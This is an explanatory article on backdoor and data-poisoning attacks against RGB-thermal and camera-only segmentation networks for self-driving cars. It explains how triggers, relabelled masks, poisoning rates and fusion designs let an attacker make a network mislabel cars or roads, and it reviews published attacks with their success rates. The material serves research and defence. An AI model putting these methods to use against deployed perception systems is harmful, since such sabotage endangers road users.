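# Backdoor and poisoning attacks on RGB-thermal segmentation for autonomous driving

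## What is RGB-thermal segmentation, and what is a backdoor?

RGB-thermal (RGB-T) segmentation is a computer-vision technique in which a neural network takes two pictures of the same view, one from an ordinary colour camera and one from a thermal camera, and gives every pixel a class such as road, car or person. Much of the research is aimed at self-driving vehicles, which have to work at night and in bad weather, when a colour camera records too little. A backdoor is a hidden fault that an attacker plants in such a network during its training. The network performs normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the scene, and then it mislabels something of the attacker's choosing. Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) published the first backdoor attack designed for RGB-T segmentation in *Object-Level Backdoor Attacks in RGB-T Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Modality Trigger Optimization*.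 They aimed to make the network mislabel a car.

### What a thermal camera records

A colour camera depends on light that the sun, a street lamp or a headlamp throws onto the scene. The thermal cameras in this research work in the long-wave infrared, at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres, where objects supply the radiation themselves. Everything above absolute zero radiates, and warmer things radiate more. Wien's displacement law, which Gade and Moeslund (2014), in *Thermal Cameras and Applications*, set out along with the rest of the physics, gives the wavelength at which an object radiates most strongly:

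peak wavelength in metres = 0.002898 / temperature in kelvin

An object at 300 K, roughly the temperature of a warm room, emits most strongly at about 9.7 micrometres, well inside the thermal camera's band. According to Laser Focus World's *LWIR cameras are the powerhouse behind thermal imaging* (2020), the sun is comparatively weak at these wavelengths, which helps explain why glare affects a thermal camera less than a colour one.

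The usual detector in a thermal camera is a microbolometer. *VisionSIM* (2026), a paper on simulating robot sensors, describes each pixel as a tiny, thermally isolated membrane. Incoming radiation warms the membrane and changes its electrical resistance, which the camera turns into a grey value, normally brighter for hotter. The membrane responds on a timescale of 5 to 15 milliseconds, so a moving hot object leaves a smear. The grey value also depends on the surface's emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 for how efficiently it radiates. Human skin is close to 1 and polished silver is about 0.02. Shiny metal mostly reflects the radiation of its surroundings and can look cold when it is warm, which complicates putting a trigger in front of a thermal camera.

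People stand out in a thermal image because their bodies hold a steady temperature, usually different from that of the street. The camera doesn't need the scene to be lit, so darkness makes no difference, and smoke makes little. *Multi-Sensor Visibility Study based on a Hot Smoke Experiment in a Tunnel* (Ladstaedter, Schraml and Studnicka, 2023) tested several sensors by burning a car tyre in an Austrian test tunnel. The sensors were pointed at ten panels 15 to 66 metres away, five of which carried small discs heated to about 40 °C. The smoke cut the colour camera's range within minutes. The thermal camera kept nearly all the heated discs in view for most of the test, and at one point it recorded a firefighter who did not appear in the colour image. But the panels themselves started at the same temperature as the tunnel and were almost invisible to the thermal camera until the fire warmed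 them, and flames or very hot smoke close to the lens sometimes washed out the picture briefly.

*Automotive sensing* (Judd, Thornton and Richards) found that light-to-moderate fog affected long-wave thermal imaging significantly less than it affected a visible-light camera. *Analysis of Thermal Imaging Performance under Extreme Foggy Conditions* (Rivera Velázquez, Khoudour and colleagues, 2022) tested thermal cameras in a chamber filled with dense fog. Cameras with a narrow angle of view (18 and 30 degrees) remained suitable for detecting objects when visibility was as low as 13 metres, and standard detection software found a pedestrian in their images at least 90% of the time. The car in these tests was electric and had been standing. Rivera Velázquez and colleagues considered this a worst case, because such a car is close to air temperature, and expected a moving car with a combustion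 engine to show more heat. A car's brightness in a thermal image therefore depends a good deal on the type of car and whether it has been driven recently.

Thermal images lack detail. Gade and Moeslund show the same room through both kinds of camera, and in the thermal picture the people are much easier to pick out, but the colours, chairs and tables are gone. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a review of sensors for autonomous vehicles, lists lower resolution as well as the missing colour and fine texture. Two people at the same temperature can be very hard to separate in a thermal image when one is partly behind the other. The printed chessboard that engineers use to calibrate ordinary cameras also fails on a thermal camera unless they heat it or build it from different materials, because black and white squares at the same temperature look much alike. The reason to use both sensors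 is that they mostly fail under different conditions.

### From two images to one label map

Semantic segmentation assigns each pixel in an image exactly one class from a fixed list. *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors in camera-only segmentation, defines the task for an image H pixels high and W pixels wide and a list of K classes. The network outputs K probabilities for every pixel, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. The output does not separate individual objects, so two cars that overlap in the picture form a single region labelled "car".

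Most RGB-thermal networks have two streams, one per sensor. *Frequency-Guided Fusion For RGB-Thermal Semantic Segmentation* (Canıtez and Erkent, 2026) describes a recent example. For a street scene from MFNet, a widely used dataset of 480-by-640-pixel images, the colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and the thermal image enters as one. Each image goes to its own encoder, a stack of learned filters that turns pixels into features, which are numbers that respond to edges and textures at first and to larger, more meaningful patterns deeper in. The two encoders have the same design but separate weights, the numbers set during training. Each encoder has four stages. From one stage to the next, the grid halves in height and width, and the number of features at each position doubles, from 96 at the first stage to 768 at the last.

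At each of the four stages, a module combines the colour and thermal features into one fused set, though designs differ a great deal in how they do this. The decoder then brings the four fused sets to a common size so that it can combine the meaning from the coarse sets with the outlines from the fine ones. A final layer produces nine scores for each of the 307,200 pixels, one for each MFNet class, and each pixel gets the class with the highest score.

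To train such a network, a developer needs pairs of RGB and thermal images, each with a label mask that gives the class of every pixel. Training repeatedly compares the network's output with the mask, without checking that the mask is correct, and adjusts the weights in the encoders, fusion modules and decoder to reduce the difference.

### Poisoned data, backdoors and adversarial examples

Data poisoning means altering training examples or their labels so that the trained model misbehaves. The share of examples that the attacker has altered is the poisoning rate, which Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write as

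poisoning rate = number of altered examples / number of training examples

The number of poisoned pairs can be small. One of the two datasets Jiao and colleagues used has 1,220 training pairs, so a 5% poisoning rate is 61 pairs.

Poisoning can create a backdoor. The attacker adds the same trigger to each altered image and changes its label to match the desired error. In image classification, the attacker replaces the image's single label. In segmentation, the attacker relabels only part of the mask. The true class of the relabeled region is called the victim class, and the false class it receives is the target class. If the victim class is "car" and the target class is "road", the network labels a car as open road when the trigger is present.

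During training, the trigger repeatedly appears with the false label, and the easiest way for the network to fit those examples is to treat the trigger as evidence for the target class. Images without the trigger lack that evidence, so the network labels them as usual. The trigger does not have to touch the victim object, because a segmentation network labels each pixel partly from its surroundings. *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation* (Lan, Gu and colleagues, 2023) exploits this by placing a pattern elsewhere in the scene to make the network mislabel cars. The attack is class-level, meaning that it mislabels every object of the victim class in the image. Jiao and colleagues built an object-level attack, which mislabels only the object that carries the trigger.

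Abbasi and colleagues use the term "dirty-label poisoning" for attacks that repaint the mask. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only the image and its label remains plausible, so someone who checks labels against pictures finds nothing wrong. An attacker can also create a backdoor without poisoning data, by editing the weights of a finished model, publishing a tampered encoder for others to build on, or flipping individual bits in the memory of the machine that runs the model.

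A backdoor attacker creates a weakness in a model in advance, by tampering with the model or its training data, and afterwards needs only to show the trigger. Adversarial examples, the better-known way of making a vision model fail, are inputs altered at test time to exploit a weakness already present in a model whose data, training and weights are intact. Thermal cameras have drawn many of these test-time attacks. *Heat is On*, as summarised in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of thermal attacks on vehicles, exploited the image processing inside commercial thermal cameras and cut a standard detection score by roughly 45% for a system that combined colour and thermal images. Auditing that system's training data would not have helped, because the attack did not alter it. An audit might help against a backdoor, but the usual check, a good score on ordinary test images,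 is close to useless.

The two types of attack can overlap. Abbasi and colleagues mention hybrid attacks that need both a poisoned model and a specially computed disturbance at test time.

### How researchers score an attack

The standard measure of a segmentation network is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For one class, intersection over union (IoU) compares the region that the network gave to the class with the region that truly belongs to it:

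IoU = correctly labelled pixels / (correctly labelled pixels + missed pixels + wrongly added pixels)

Suppose a car covers 4,000 pixels. An untampered network labels 3,800 of them "car", misses the other 200, and wrongly labels 300 pixels of road "car". The IoU is 3,800 / 4,300, or about 88%. The mIoU is the average IoU over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Scores on hard datasets are lower than newcomers might expect. The best version of Canıtez and Erkent's network reaches 61.73% on MFNet, ahead of every method they compared it with.

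Three further numbers describe a backdoor. Lan and colleagues introduced them for camera-only segmentation, and Jiao and colleagues adapted them to two sensors.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked pixels that receive the target class:

ASR = victim pixels labelled as the target class / all attacked victim pixels

Suppose the attacker's trigger appears on the invented car, and the target class is "sign". If the model labels 3,463 of the car's 4,000 pixels as "sign", the ASR is 3,463 / 4,000, or about 86.6%. The other 537 pixels don't count as successes, whether the model labels them "car" or "road". ASR is a share of pixels, though it is easy to misread as a share of cars. Over a whole test set, an ASR of 86.6% could mean that the model labels most of every car as "sign", or that it labels most cars entirely as "sign" and a few correctly. The difference matters when a vehicle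 has to decide whether to brake.

Clean accuracy (CBA) is the backdoored model's mIoU on untouched images. It means little without the score of the same network trained on unpoisoned data, because the gap between the two is what a developer might notice. That gap can be tiny. In one of Lan and colleagues' experiments, clean accuracy fell from 73.56% to 73.19% while the ASR was 93%.

Accuracy under attack (PBA) is the mIoU on images that contain the trigger, excluding the attacked object. For the invented car, that means scoring the remaining 303,200 pixels of a 480-by-640 image. A high value shows that the trigger changes little beyond what the attacker intended.

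Lan and colleagues count all pixels of the victim class in the ASR and exclude them all from accuracy under attack. Jiao and colleagues treat only the object with the trigger this way, and any other car in the picture must still be labelled as a car. The ASRs from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

How worrying these attacks are depends on how realistic their assumptions are, and most of the segmentation work shares the same ones. Lan and colleagues assume that the attacker is a third-party data supplier who alters only a small share of the training images and their masks, since many wrong labels would be easy to spot. The developer then trains the network without the supplier's involvement. Zhang and colleagues state a stricter assumption. Their attacker knows the general task but not the network's architecture or weights, and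 so must collect similar data and train a surrogate, a substitute model for preparing the attack. Once the trained network is in use on the road, the attacker places the trigger in the scene, for instance as a printed patch or sticker, without touching the vehicle.

This threat model excludes tampered encoders, although developers of two-stream networks often start from encoders that someone else trained, as Canıtez and Erkent do for both streams. The published evidence on RGB-thermal segmentation concerns poisoned data. Each training example consists of a colour image, a thermal image, and a mask shared by both images, and the attacker in Jiao and colleagues' work alters all three.

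## Why does a second sensor not protect the network from poisoned training data?

A second sensor does not protect the network from poisoned training data, even though it seems to force an attacker to fool both cameras. A patch that makes a car resemble open road to a colour camera does not change the heat of the engine, so the thermal camera still records a car. Engineers use similar redundancy in aircraft, where a system with three airspeed sensors can discard the one that disagrees with the other two.

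An RGB-T network has only two sensors, so when they disagree, there is no majority to indicate which one is wrong. Most designs also merge the colour and thermal features long before they label a pixel, so they don't produce two separate readings to compare. The bigger problem is in training, where both streams learn from the same label mask.

### One label mask teaches both streams

Take the simplest possible two-sensor network, in which each stream gives every class a score at every pixel and the network adds them:

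total score for a class = colour score + thermal score

A function called softmax turns the totals into probabilities that sum to 1. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, penalises the network for giving the labelled class a low probability, and the correction it sends back to each total score is proportional to

label − predicted probability

where the label is 1 for the class in the mask and 0 for every other class. Because the total is a plain sum, the colour score and the thermal score receive the same correction.

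Suppose each sensor gives a car pixel a score of 2 for "car" and 0 for "road". The totals are 4 and 0, which give "car" a probability of about 98%. If an attacker has relabelled the pixel as "road", the training correction is +0.98 for "road" and −0.98 for "car" in both the colour and thermal streams. Even if the attacker has not altered the thermal image, it is now paired with a false label.

Now suppose that only the colour image contains the trigger, and that one car in twenty has a false label. In the thermal images the poisoned cars look like all the others, so the nineteen correctly labelled cars push the thermal scores back towards "car". In the colour images the trigger appears only with the false label, so no correctly labelled example weakens the link between the trigger and "road". Training leaves the thermal stream able to recognise cars and strengthens the response to the trigger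 until it wins. Say the trigger ends up adding 6 to the colour stream's score for "road":

| | Car | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Colour stream | 2 | 6 |
| Thermal stream | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 6 |

The network labels the pixel "road" with a probability of about 88%, although the thermal stream still indicates a car. With both sensors, the trigger must add just over 4 to change the label, compared with just over 2 with colour alone. But training supplies the extra strength, so the attacker doesn't have to. When the trigger adds exactly 4, the two classes tie at 50% and the loss on the poisoned pixels is still high, so training continues to strengthen the network's response to the trigger.

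Real networks use more elaborate losses, some of which might help an attacker. Canıtez and Erkent combine six losses, all computed from the same mask, and add more at intermediate levels of the decoder. Two of the six concentrate on pixels that are hard to classify. This is a sensible way to learn difficult objects, but early in training those pixels are likely to include falsely labelled ones. The training also gives rare classes more weight, so a car relabelled as a speed bump would count for more than one relabelled as background. Canıtez and Erkent did not train on poisoned data, so the size of these effects is unknown.

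Giving each sensor its own output would not necessarily solve the problem either. *RTFDNet* (Tan and Liang, 2026) has three decoders, one for colour, one for thermal and one for the fused features, so that it can continue on one sensor if the other fails. During training, the two single-sensor branches learn to match the features and predictions of the fused branch, but the fused branch does not learn from them. This works well for sensor failure, but if the fused branch had learned a backdoor, the other two would be trained to match its false predictions.

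### How the networks combine the two images

The crudest way to combine the sensors is to add the thermal image to the colour image as a fourth channel. The MFNet paper, which introduced a network and a dataset of the same name, found that two separate encoders worked better. According to *PST900* (2019), a paper on another RGB-T dataset, the MFNet paper also found that a fourth channel often did worse than colour alone when the images were slightly misaligned.

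According to *Residual Spatial Fusion Network for RGB-Thermal Semantic Segmentation* (2023), MFNet uses the same kind of encoder for the colour and thermal images and then concatenates their features, placing the two lists of numbers side by side. Jiao and colleagues call this type of design symmetric because it treats the sensors equally. The layers that follow learn from the labels how much weight to give each number. If a colour feature responds to the trigger and predicts the poisoned labels well, training gives it a large weight.

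RTFNet treats the thermal image as a supplement. At each stage it adds the thermal features, element by element, to those in the colour stream, much as in the invented example above. A strong response to a trigger survives the addition unless the thermal features cancel it, and later layers receive only the sum, with no record of which sensor contributed what. *Channel and Spatial Relation-Propagation Network for RGB-Thermal Semantic Segmentation* (2023) criticises one-way designs as less effective at night, when the thermal image matters more. It also warns that mixing features in both directions can contaminate one sensor's features with the other's. It is referring to ordinary differences between the cameras, but a trigger's features could spread the same way.

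EAEFNet, the network that Jiao and colleagues attacked, uses attention, which means that it computes weights from the input itself and uses them to strengthen or weaken features. Tan and Liang took up its central idea in their own network. For each type of feature, they summarise the colour stream in one number, R, and the thermal stream in another, T. The share of each stream's signal that passes into the other is

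exchange = 1 − σ(R × T)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If R and T are both 2, the exchange is about 0.02. If R is 2 and T is −2, it is about 0.98. Tan and Liang reason that opposite signs mean the two cameras have picked up different, complementary things, so each stream should borrow from the other. That is reasonable on clean data. With a trigger that only the colour camera records, the same rule could copy the trigger's features into the thermal stream precisely because the sensors disagree.

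Canıtez and Erkent's network goes further and estimates how reliable the colour image is. In the first two of its four stages, it blurs the thermal features to keep the broad warm regions, subtracts the blurred version from the original to isolate the edges, and recombines the two with learned weights. It then computes

fused features = R + correction(s × R, T)

where R now stands for the colour features, T for the recombined thermal features, and s for the estimated reliability of the colour image, between 0 and 1. The correction can be negative, so the network can cancel noise in a dark colour image.

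This is unlikely to stop a trigger. The network calculates s from the colour features averaged over the whole image, and a patch covering 1% of the image may hardly change that average. Even if s fell to zero, it would affect only the copy of R inside the correction, and the other copy would still pass through at full strength. In the last two stages, separate gates weight the colour and thermal features. These weights do not have to add up to 1, so increasing the thermal weight does not necessarily reduce the colour weight.

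*Spectral-Aware Global Fusion for RGB-Thermal Semantic Segmentation* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how the two sensors' edges and textures interact, and a small patterned trigger consists largely of edges and texture.

All these networks learn from the labels when to rely on each camera. A gate can learn to rely less on a dark colour image, because predictions based on it don't match the labels. It can't learn to rely less on a trigger this way, because the trigger perfectly predicts the label in the poisoned examples.

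### How much a fused network depends on each sensor

Training a network on two sensors doesn't guarantee that it will use both well. Shin, Lee and Kweon (2023) argue in *Complementary Random Masking for RGB-Thermal Semantic Segmentation* that RGB-T networks easily come to rely too much on one sensor. Their method hides random parts of the images during training to counter this.

Tan and Liang compared how several networks perform on the MFNet dataset when one image is missing. The scores are mIoU in per cent:

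| Network | Both images | Colour only | Thermal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFNet | 39.7 | 24.8 | 16.6 |
| RTFNet | 53.2 | 37.3 | 24.6 |
| FEANet | 55.3 | 8.7 | 48.7 |
| EAEFNet | 59.0 | 35.2 | 41.7 |
| Shin and colleagues' network | 59.1 | 51.0 | 50.2 |
| Tan and Liang's network (larger version) | 60.1 | 56.1 | 54.9 |

RTFNet loses more than half its score without the colour image. Jiao and colleagues classify both RTFNet and FEANet as networks that use thermal to supplement colour, yet FEANet almost completely fails without the thermal image. A network's layout is evidently a poor guide to which sensor it depends on. Tan and Liang also report that a fused network that loses a sensor often does worse than one trained only on the remaining sensor. The last two rows show that training for missing sensors greatly reduces this dependence.

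The result also depends on what replaces the missing image. *IVGF* (2024), a general framework for infrared and visible images, used the remaining image in place of the missing one. On the MFNet dataset, its segmentation performance fell by 13.2% without the visible image and 9.8% without the infrared one. On the MSRS dataset, it fell by 27.0% and 7.2%, respectively.

A sensor can also be working but provide little information, as a colour camera often does at night. The smallest version of Canıtez and Erkent's network scores 54.54% on daytime images and 63.04% on night-time ones. They suggest that its compact encoder relies mainly on thermal cues when the colour image is poor. If so, a trigger in the colour image might have less influence at night.

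Other designs try to control how much the network relies on each sensor. Li, Chu and Sun (2026), in *Spatial Balancing for RGB-Thermal Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, found that segmentation was generally worse near the centre of the image, where distant road users cluster and the colour image is noisier. Their training method favours thermal features there, which might make a colour trigger on a distant car less effective. *Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures* (2025) predicts that networks that choose their main sensor case by case will be the most robust. One such network, MAGIC, chooses the sensor whose features are most similar to the combined features. A colour trigger could lead it to choose the colour camera, because a strong response in the colour stream also pulls the combined features towards the colour features.

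*Robust Pedestrian Detection with Uncertain Modality* (Bie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small router that estimates which cameras are available to a pedestrian detector. The router was trained on whether each image was present. A colour image with a trigger is still present, so the router would presumably let it through.

Tests with missing images measure how much a network depends on each sensor, which is only loosely related to how well it resists a backdoor, because a trigger adds false evidence rather than removing real evidence. The scores in the table also average over all classes, and a network might recognise cars from heat much better than it recognises traffic cones. The sensor that matters more in these tests may not be the one that matters more in an attack. EAEFNet scores higher with the thermal image alone than with the colour image alone, but when Jiao and colleagues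 poisoned it, the colour texture was the dominant factor.

### A camera trigger against a camera-lidar detector

*BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether poisoned data from one sensor can defeat a system that fuses two. It attacks detectors that draw three-dimensional boxes around vehicles by combining camera images with data from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a sparse cloud of points. As in RGB-T segmentation, each training example has two recordings and one set of labels. The attack alters the camera images and the labelled boxes but leaves the lidar data unchanged.

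Fusion did weaken the three older camera-only attacks that were tested first. The detectors project each lidar point onto the camera image and attach the camera features at that spot. Most camera pixels have no lidar point, so the detector ignores most of a small trigger, and the part it uses changes from one image to the next. The older attacks succeeded only 5% to 8% of the time on the Focals Conv-F detector. On MVX-Net, they succeeded 39% to 49% of the time, but they also cut the detector's score on clean images from 93.75% to 65% or less, which a developer would notice.

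This protection came from the gaps between lidar points. A third detector, EPNet, fills those gaps by blending features from neighbouring pixels. Two of the three older attacks succeeded against it more than 92% of the time, even though it also used lidar data.

The BadFusion attack uses a patch of almost uniform colour as its trigger, so the patch looks much the same whichever of its pixels the detector uses. Chaturvedi and colleagues placed it where the lidar points were densest. They trained a separate model to predict the densest area from the camera image, so the attacker would not need the lidar reading when using the trigger. The patch measured 15 by 15 pixels, the poisoning rate was 15%, and the false labels shrank the boxes by 75%.

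| Detector | Attack success | Clean score after poisoning | Clean score without poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVX-Net | 95.28% | 88.65% | 93.75% |
| Focals Conv-F | 90.54% | 95.13% | 94.83% |
| EPNet | 92.44% | 95.65% | 94.38% |

Success here means that the predicted box shrank. In another version of the attack, the car vanished from MVX-Net's output in 90% to 95% of cases. Adding noise to the camera images, compressing them, or retraining the model with strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights) left the success rate on MVX-Net at 93% or more. A larger trigger, a 20-by-20-pixel patch, reduced the success rate to 62% at the same poisoning rate, apparently because the part that reached the detector varied more.

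Chaturvedi and colleagues made these edits digitally to KITTI, a public driving dataset, used a high poisoning rate, and evaluated only cars that were easy to detect. Still, clean lidar data did not prevent the backdoor from forming or working, which counters the main objection to an attack on one sensor. RGB-T networks probably offer less accidental protection than these detectors because their two images cover the same grid of pixels, leaving no gaps to hide most of a colour trigger.

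### When one trigger carries the whole backdoor

An attacker can also put a trigger in both inputs, as Jiao and colleagues do. In *When One Modality Rules Them All*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that such a backdoor in InstructPix2Pix neither needed both triggers nor worked better with both. InstructPix2Pix is a diffusion model (a type of image generator) that edits a picture according to a written instruction. They put a visual trigger in the picture and a trigger phrase in the text, and trained the model to produce a fixed target image in response.

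To divide the credit, they ran the model with no trigger, with each trigger alone, and with both. For each run they computed a value v, which is the output's similarity to the attacker's target minus its similarity to the correct output. The contribution of the image trigger is its average effect with and without the text trigger:

image contribution = ½ [v(image) − v(none)] + ½ [v(both) − v(text)]

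The text trigger's contribution is calculated with the same formula, with the roles swapped. Both contributions are Shapley values, a standard way of sharing credit in game theory. If v is −0.5 with no trigger, −0.4 with only the image trigger, 0.5 with only the text trigger, and 0.5 with both, then the image trigger contributes 0.05 and the text trigger 0.95.

The text trigger also had much more effect than the image trigger in the actual experiments. Across three pairs of triggers and poisoning rates from 1% to 10%, the text trigger contributed between 0.74 and 1.00 and the image trigger between 0.004 and 0.14. Using both never produced more than the sum of their separate effects. Wang and colleagues call this pattern backdoor modality collapse. It happened even when every poisoned example contained both triggers, so an attacker who trains with two triggers may later need only one.

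When Wang and colleagues poisoned only the images, the model did learn the image triggers, which succeeded 61% to 78% of the time, compared with 99.6% for text triggers trained alone. They hypothesize that the text trigger gives a stronger and more consistent training signal, so once the model can fit the poisoned examples from the text, training does little to make it learn the image trigger as well.

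Wang and colleagues' numbers don't transfer to RGB-T segmentation, because they come from one model and one dataset of celebrity portraits, and a short phrase differs from a photograph far more than a thermal image does from a colour one. But the mechanism could apply to any network with two inputs, because training tends to favour whichever trigger is easier to learn. A high ASR with both triggers present therefore doesn't show that both are necessary. Researchers have to test each trigger alone on the same poisoned model to find out.

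### How poison gets in

Data from the two cameras usually reach the developer together, even if the cameras are independent on the vehicle. A public dataset supplies the colour image, the thermal image and the mask as one package, so anyone who publishes a poisoned dataset, or tampers with a copy of a clean one, can alter all three.

A developer who collects new images may pay an outside company to label them, because drawing a mask for each one is slow. A dishonest labeller may be able to change only the masks, not the images. To create a backdoor, the labeller would then have to choose a trigger that already appears in some scenes and relabel the cars in those scenes. The RGB and thermal images would both be authentic, so comparing them would not reveal the attack.

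An attacker can also introduce a backdoor through pretrained weights. Both encoders in Canıtez and Erkent's network start from weights trained on ImageNet-22k, a large image collection. If two encoders start from the same published weights, one tampered file can affect both. Later training on street scenes changes the weights but may not remove a backdoor.

Outsourced training gives an attacker the most control. A contractor that trains the network can poison the data, change the loss or tamper with the finished model. Inspecting the images and masks before sending them to the contractor would not reveal these attacks, because they happen afterward.

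## How do backdoor attacks on camera-only segmentation work?

Researchers have published several backdoor attacks on camera-only segmentation since 2021. All of them poison the training data, and they differ mainly in the trigger, its position relative to the victim object, and which pixels get a false label.

### Changing a map of labels

A street scene of 512 by 1,024 pixels has 524,288 labels, compared with a classifier's one, and the attacker has to decide which of them to change and to what. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Semantic Segmentation Models*, the first attack of this kind, write the decision as a grid with a row for each true class and a column for each assigned class. Every row contains a single 1. With three classes, the grid that turns cars into road is:

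| True class | Labelled road | Labelled car | Labelled person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The attacker applies the grid to each image's own mask, so every poisoned image gets a different false mask. Cars are relabeled as road wherever they appear, and everything else keeps its true label. Cityscapes, a widely used street dataset with 19 classes, has 342 such pairs of victim and target class.

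A grid like this can describe only class-level attacks, because all cars share one row. In an object-level attack, two cars in the same picture receive different labels, so the attacker also needs to know which pixels belong to which car. (Li and colleagues call their own attack "object-level", but it relabels every person in the image, which makes it class-level.)

Training a network to relabel one class is harder than training it to replace the whole mask. Li and colleagues also applied the classifier attack directly, pairing every triggered image with the same road-scene mask. This succeeded on 97% to 99% of pixels. When they relabelled only people, as palm trees, the attack success rate (ASR) was 78% to 83%, even though they poisoned about twice the share of images. In *ConSeg*, Abbasi, Gong and colleagues (2025) suggest that segmentation networks learn which classes occur together, so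 a false label amid correctly labelled surroundings contradicts what the network has learned from other images. With one fixed mask, the network can ignore the surroundings and respond to the trigger alone.

### From a black line to an object in the scene

The trigger in the 2021 attack was a black line, eight pixels wide, along the top of the image. Li and colleagues trained three networks on ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes, with a poisoning rate of nearly 20%. Accuracy on clean images stayed level or rose slightly.

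They also tested walls as a trigger, which required no change to any image. In every training picture that contained both a wall and a person, they relabelled the person as a palm tree. The ASR was 72% to 76%, not far below that of the black line. A dishonest labeller can therefore plant a backdoor by changing only the masks. But walls are so common that the attacker would have little control over when the backdoor activates.

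A line along the edge of the image is also of little use on a street, where the attacker can change the scene but not the camera's output. In the Object-Free Backdoor Attack (Mao et al., 2023), the attacker places a patch on the object to be mislabelled. According to *RePAIR* (Brosch and Maag, 2026), a paper on repairing backdoored models, the target class is fixed but the victim class varies during training. The attacker can therefore choose the victim later by deciding where to put the patch.

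Other groups re-ran Object-Free and got middling results. Lan and colleagues measured an ASR of 60% on Cityscapes, and Zhang and colleagues measured 79% on BDD100K, a more varied driving dataset. Lan and colleagues' comparison is hard to interpret because they give a poisoning rate of 10%, but the figures for their own attack match those they report elsewhere for 5%.

### The Influencer attack

In their attack, Influencer, Lan and colleagues kept the trigger off the objects they wanted the model to mislabel, because someone who leaves a picture by the roadside can't control where the cars will be. They used a Hello Kitty picture of 55 by 55 pixels, about 0.6% of a Cityscapes image, and relabelled cars as road. The basic version places the picture at a random spot on a single surface, such as a pavement or a wall.

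Nearest-neighbour injection (NNI) places the trigger at the permitted position closest to the victim instead of at a random one. For each permitted position, the attacker computes the distance from the trigger's centre to the nearest victim pixel, then picks the position with the smallest distance. This puts the trigger right beside the pixels the network has to mislabel.

Pixel random labelling (PRL) adds noise to the label mask without changing the trigger's position. In each poisoned image, the attacker picks 50,000 pixels outside the victim, nearly a tenth of the image, and gives each one a random class that occurs somewhere in the same image. A network can't predict these labels from the pixels themselves, but it can do somewhat better than chance by learning which classes the whole image contains. This requires using distant parts of the image, where the trigger may be. Abbasi and colleagues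 object that the rationale for PRL remains unexplained, but one of Lan and colleagues' experiments fits the explanation above. Random classes from the same image steadily raised the attack success rate (ASR), while a single fixed class for all the chosen pixels lowered it.

The ASRs on DeepLabV3, a convolutional network (one built from small filters that slide across the image), were as follows, in per cent:

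| Poisoning rate | Basic | NNI | PRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27.7 | 54.9 | 66.9 |
| 5% | 62.1 | 82.5 | 92.5 |
| 10% | 72.3 | 87.1 | 95.1 |
| 20% | 93.0 | 95.5 | 96.8 |

Cityscapes has 2,975 training images, so a 1% poisoning rate means altering about 30 of them. With PRL, that was enough to make the model label two-thirds of all car pixels as road.

NNI outperforms the basic attack only when the trigger is close to the car. At a 5% poisoning rate, moving the trigger from within 60 pixels of a car to between 120 and 150 pixels away cut NNI's ASR from 82% to 46%, below the basic attack's 55%. PRL's ASR fell only from 92% to 91%, although a fuller table in the paper's appendix gives 84% at the longer distance. The basic attack's ASR also rises sharply with trigger size. At a 10% poisoning rate, it was below 1% with a trigger 25 pixels wide, 14% at 30 pixels and 73% at 55 pixels.

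Lan and colleagues also tested a printed trigger outdoors, running 265 video frames through the poisoned networks. The basic attack reached 60%. NNI and PRL, the refinements that had made a large difference in the digital tests, reached about 64%, only about four percentage points more. These figures are rougher than the others because the researchers used an unpoisoned network's predictions as the true labels instead of hand-drawn masks.

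### ConSeg: an ordinary object as the trigger

The ConSeg attacker cuts an ordinary object, such as a motorcycle, out of one dataset image and pastes it into others with its correct label, which looks less odd than a cartoon cat on a wall. The attacker then relabels the victim region as the target class and scatters a few pixels of other classes over it. If the target is "road", these are the classes that most often appear with road, such as pavement and car. By default the attacker uses 20 pixels, four from each of five classes, compared with 50,000 for PRL. Abbasi and colleagues intend these pixels to give the victim region the context that real road would have.

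At a 10% poisoning rate, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 94% and nearly 100% across three datasets and six versions of three convolutional networks. Relabelling alone, with a natural trigger and no scattered pixels, gave an ASR of 71% to 96%. Influencer did slightly better than ConSeg on four of the six networks on Cityscapes, but ConSeg did better on all six on BDD100K.

However, these networks were weak. Abbasi and colleagues shrank every image to 256 by 256 pixels, and clean accuracy on Cityscapes with ConSeg was only 37% to 46%, compared with about 73% in Lan and colleagues' experiments. Their victim class on Cityscapes was "rider", which is small and easy to miss at that size. A poor network may label some riders as road even without a trigger, and the main comparison doesn't include an unpoisoned network to show whether this happened. Li and colleagues and Lan and colleagues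 both tested unpoisoned networks and found ASRs of 0% and 0.13%, respectively.

Abbasi and colleagues also replaced the motorcycle with others that the network had not seen during poisoning, including some from another dataset. The ASR stayed close to 94%. The network had apparently learned to respond to motorcycles in general, so the attacker doesn't need one exact picture. Passing motorcycles might also trigger the backdoor by accident, which would make it easier to discover.

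### BADSEG: four kinds of false label

All the attacks on driving scenes so far make an object vanish into its surroundings. BADSEG, the framework that Zhang and colleagues published in March 2026, covers the other combinations as well. It distinguishes objects, which one can count, from background such as road, sky and vegetation. An attacker can turn one object into another, erase an object, conjure one up on an empty road, or turn one kind of background into another, such as a pavement into a drivable road. The ASRs on BDD100K, in per cent, were:

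| Attack | Classes tested | ConvNeXt-T | PSPNet | DeepLabV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object to object | Car to person | 93.5 | 90.9 | 93.7 |
| Object to background | Car to road | 94.3 | 93.3 | 91.0 |
| Background to object | Road to car | 98.4 | 97.8 | 95.9 |
| Background to background | Sidewalk to road | 93.2 | 93.2 | 90.5 |

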